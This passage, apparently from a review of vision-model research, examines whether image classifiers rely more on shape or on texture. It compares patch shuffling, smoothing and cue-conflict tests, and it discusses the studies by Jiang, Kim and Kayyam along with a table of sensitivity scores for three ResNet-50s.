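Human accuracy could provide another basis for comparison. In the 2025 experiment, people scored slightly lower on the k = 3 shuffle than on the smoothed photographs, while eleven of the twelve networks scored lower on the smoothed photographs. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that, compared with people, the networks depended more on fine detail than on coarse layout. However, people scored so close to perfect that the two conditions are only approximately matched in difficulty. At k = 6, people lost 24% of their accuracy, and the study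 had no smoothing condition nearly as hard for them, so it cannot settle whether networks rely more on what a k = 6 shuffle removes than on texture.

### Which shuffling results the objection affects

Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffling, so they never measured how much category information a shuffle destroys at each grid size. Their index, the SDI, might not be suitable for measuring this. A k = 2 shuffle moves most of an image's contents to another quadrant, which would probably raise the SDI a lot, yet the basic ResNet-50 keeps 92% of its accuracy.

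The general argument still applies to shuffling, most directly when comparing it with blurring or greyscale. It also applies when a researcher shuffles the same photographs at two grid sizes. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more at k = 6 than at k = 3, but the finer grid also destroys more, so the difference alone does not show that local shape matters more to the network than global shape. Comparisons between photographs and satellite images have a similar problem.

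A larger drop is better evidence of greater reliance when two networks are tested on the same shuffled images. In the simple formula, the share of information destroyed is the same for both, so it cancels, and the ratio of their losses equals the ratio of their reliance. A difference in the strength of the manipulation therefore cannot explain why one ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy at k = 6 and another kept 62%. It also cannot explain the gaps between adversarially trained and ordinary networks.

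The cancellation is incomplete because the damage depends partly on the network. The same cuts can destroy the features that one network detects and spare those that another detects, and false edges may be familiar to only one of the two. Equalising the SDI could not remove these differences, because both networks receive the same images, which have the same SDI values.

A test can also avoid comparing drops in accuracy by giving networks a task that requires them to use the arrangement of an image's parts, as Doshi and colleagues did with their visual anagrams.

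### Preference in a conflict and reliance on ordinary images

Even if the damage were matched, shuffling and the cue-conflict test might give different results. The cue-conflict test measures a network's preference between competing cues, while shuffling and other manipulations that remove information are meant to measure its reliance on a cue in ordinary images.

A network can favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still need shape to tell two animals apart. Suppose that fur adds 3 points to both "cat" and "dog", a cat's outline adds 2 points to "cat" alone, and elephant skin adds 3 points to "elephant". If a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2, so the network follows texture. For an ordinary cat, "cat" beats "dog" by 5 to 3. Without the outline, the two classes tie at 3 and the network can only guess between them. Without the fur, "cat"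 still wins by 2 to 0.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the usual cue-conflict score also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets a shape preference of 0.8, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The preference can rise because the network has become better at recognising shape or because it has become worse at recognising texture.

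They also question the cue-conflict pictures, because people in their survey identified the shape in 78% of them but the texture in only 42%. When CNNs could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. Limiting them to a few possible answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

Kim and colleagues built an alternative from 6,000 images that each contain a single cue. For ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, they drew the object's contours in white on black. For ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, they rearranged patches cut from inside the object. They then recorded the rank r of the right class among all the network's answers and averaged its reciprocal:

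sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

The measure is 1 if the correct class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. The table compares this measure with shape preference in the cue-conflict test for three ResNet-50s. The modern recipe is apparently the one that Burgert and colleagues tested.

| Training | Shape preference, cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
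|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.222 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Modern recipe | 0.205 | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit of 3 | 0.688 | 0.492 | 0.498 |

The modern recipe barely changed the preference for shape, but it greatly improved recognition from contours alone and, in the 2025 study, more than doubled relative accuracy at k = 6. A network can therefore lose less accuracy under shuffling and still recognise shapes better. Adversarial training tripled the preference for shape but slightly worsened recognition from contours.

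Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not make networks use shape more. This is less certain because the contour drawings, like the edge drawings Kihara and colleagues used, omit the broad areas of light and dark to which these networks respond strongly. The new measure also compares shape in one set of categories with texture in another, and people scored 99% on the shapes but 87% on the textures, so Jiang and colleagues' objection to comparing unequal manipulations applies here too.

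Reporting each measurement separately avoids some of this confusion. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does this for networks trained on objects with added textures that match the object's class with a chosen probability. It gives separate scores for images with conflicting cues, images with the texture weakened and images with the object weakened, and includes a combined score only as a secondary summary, because the components overlap.

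### Replies and further challenges

Burgert and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Jiang and colleagues, but some of their original checks are relevant to the objection. Their results were similar when they used Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter, and when they rotated patches. Performance fell more with a k = 6 shuffle than with smoothing for 88% of ImageNet classes. When they removed two kinds of information, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and worst with only colour.

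These checks make it unlikely that a few odd classes or one peculiar filter produced the result, but they don't rule out a difference in strength. If a k = 6 shuffle destroys more of the image than smoothing does, it will do more damage in most classes and also when combined with greyscale.

Kim and colleagues tested the 2025 method on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected it to show a stronger preference for shape in three networks trained to favour shape, but it indicated a shift towards texture. This is a problem for using the method to measure preference, though it was not designed for that. The expectation may also be wrong, since networks trained on stylised images have not always become more sensitive to shuffling.

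Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the older view that CNNs are biased towards texture. He objects that suppression does not fully remove either cue, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. To compare the two kinds of test on equal terms, he trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so that either cue was enough. In the test of preference, he swapped the textures, and the networks mostly followed texture. In the test of reliance, he gave them one cue at a time, and they also did better with texture than with shape.

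Such agreement is easier to get when the task has two classes and each cue identifies them perfectly. In ordinary photographs, a cat and a dog may have similar surfaces, which is why preference and reliance differ in the example of the cat. Kayyam also attributes the bias to convolution, but a fully connected network and a vision transformer showed it too. Their results are at least as much evidence for a cause the networks shared, such as the stimuli or the training, as for convolution.
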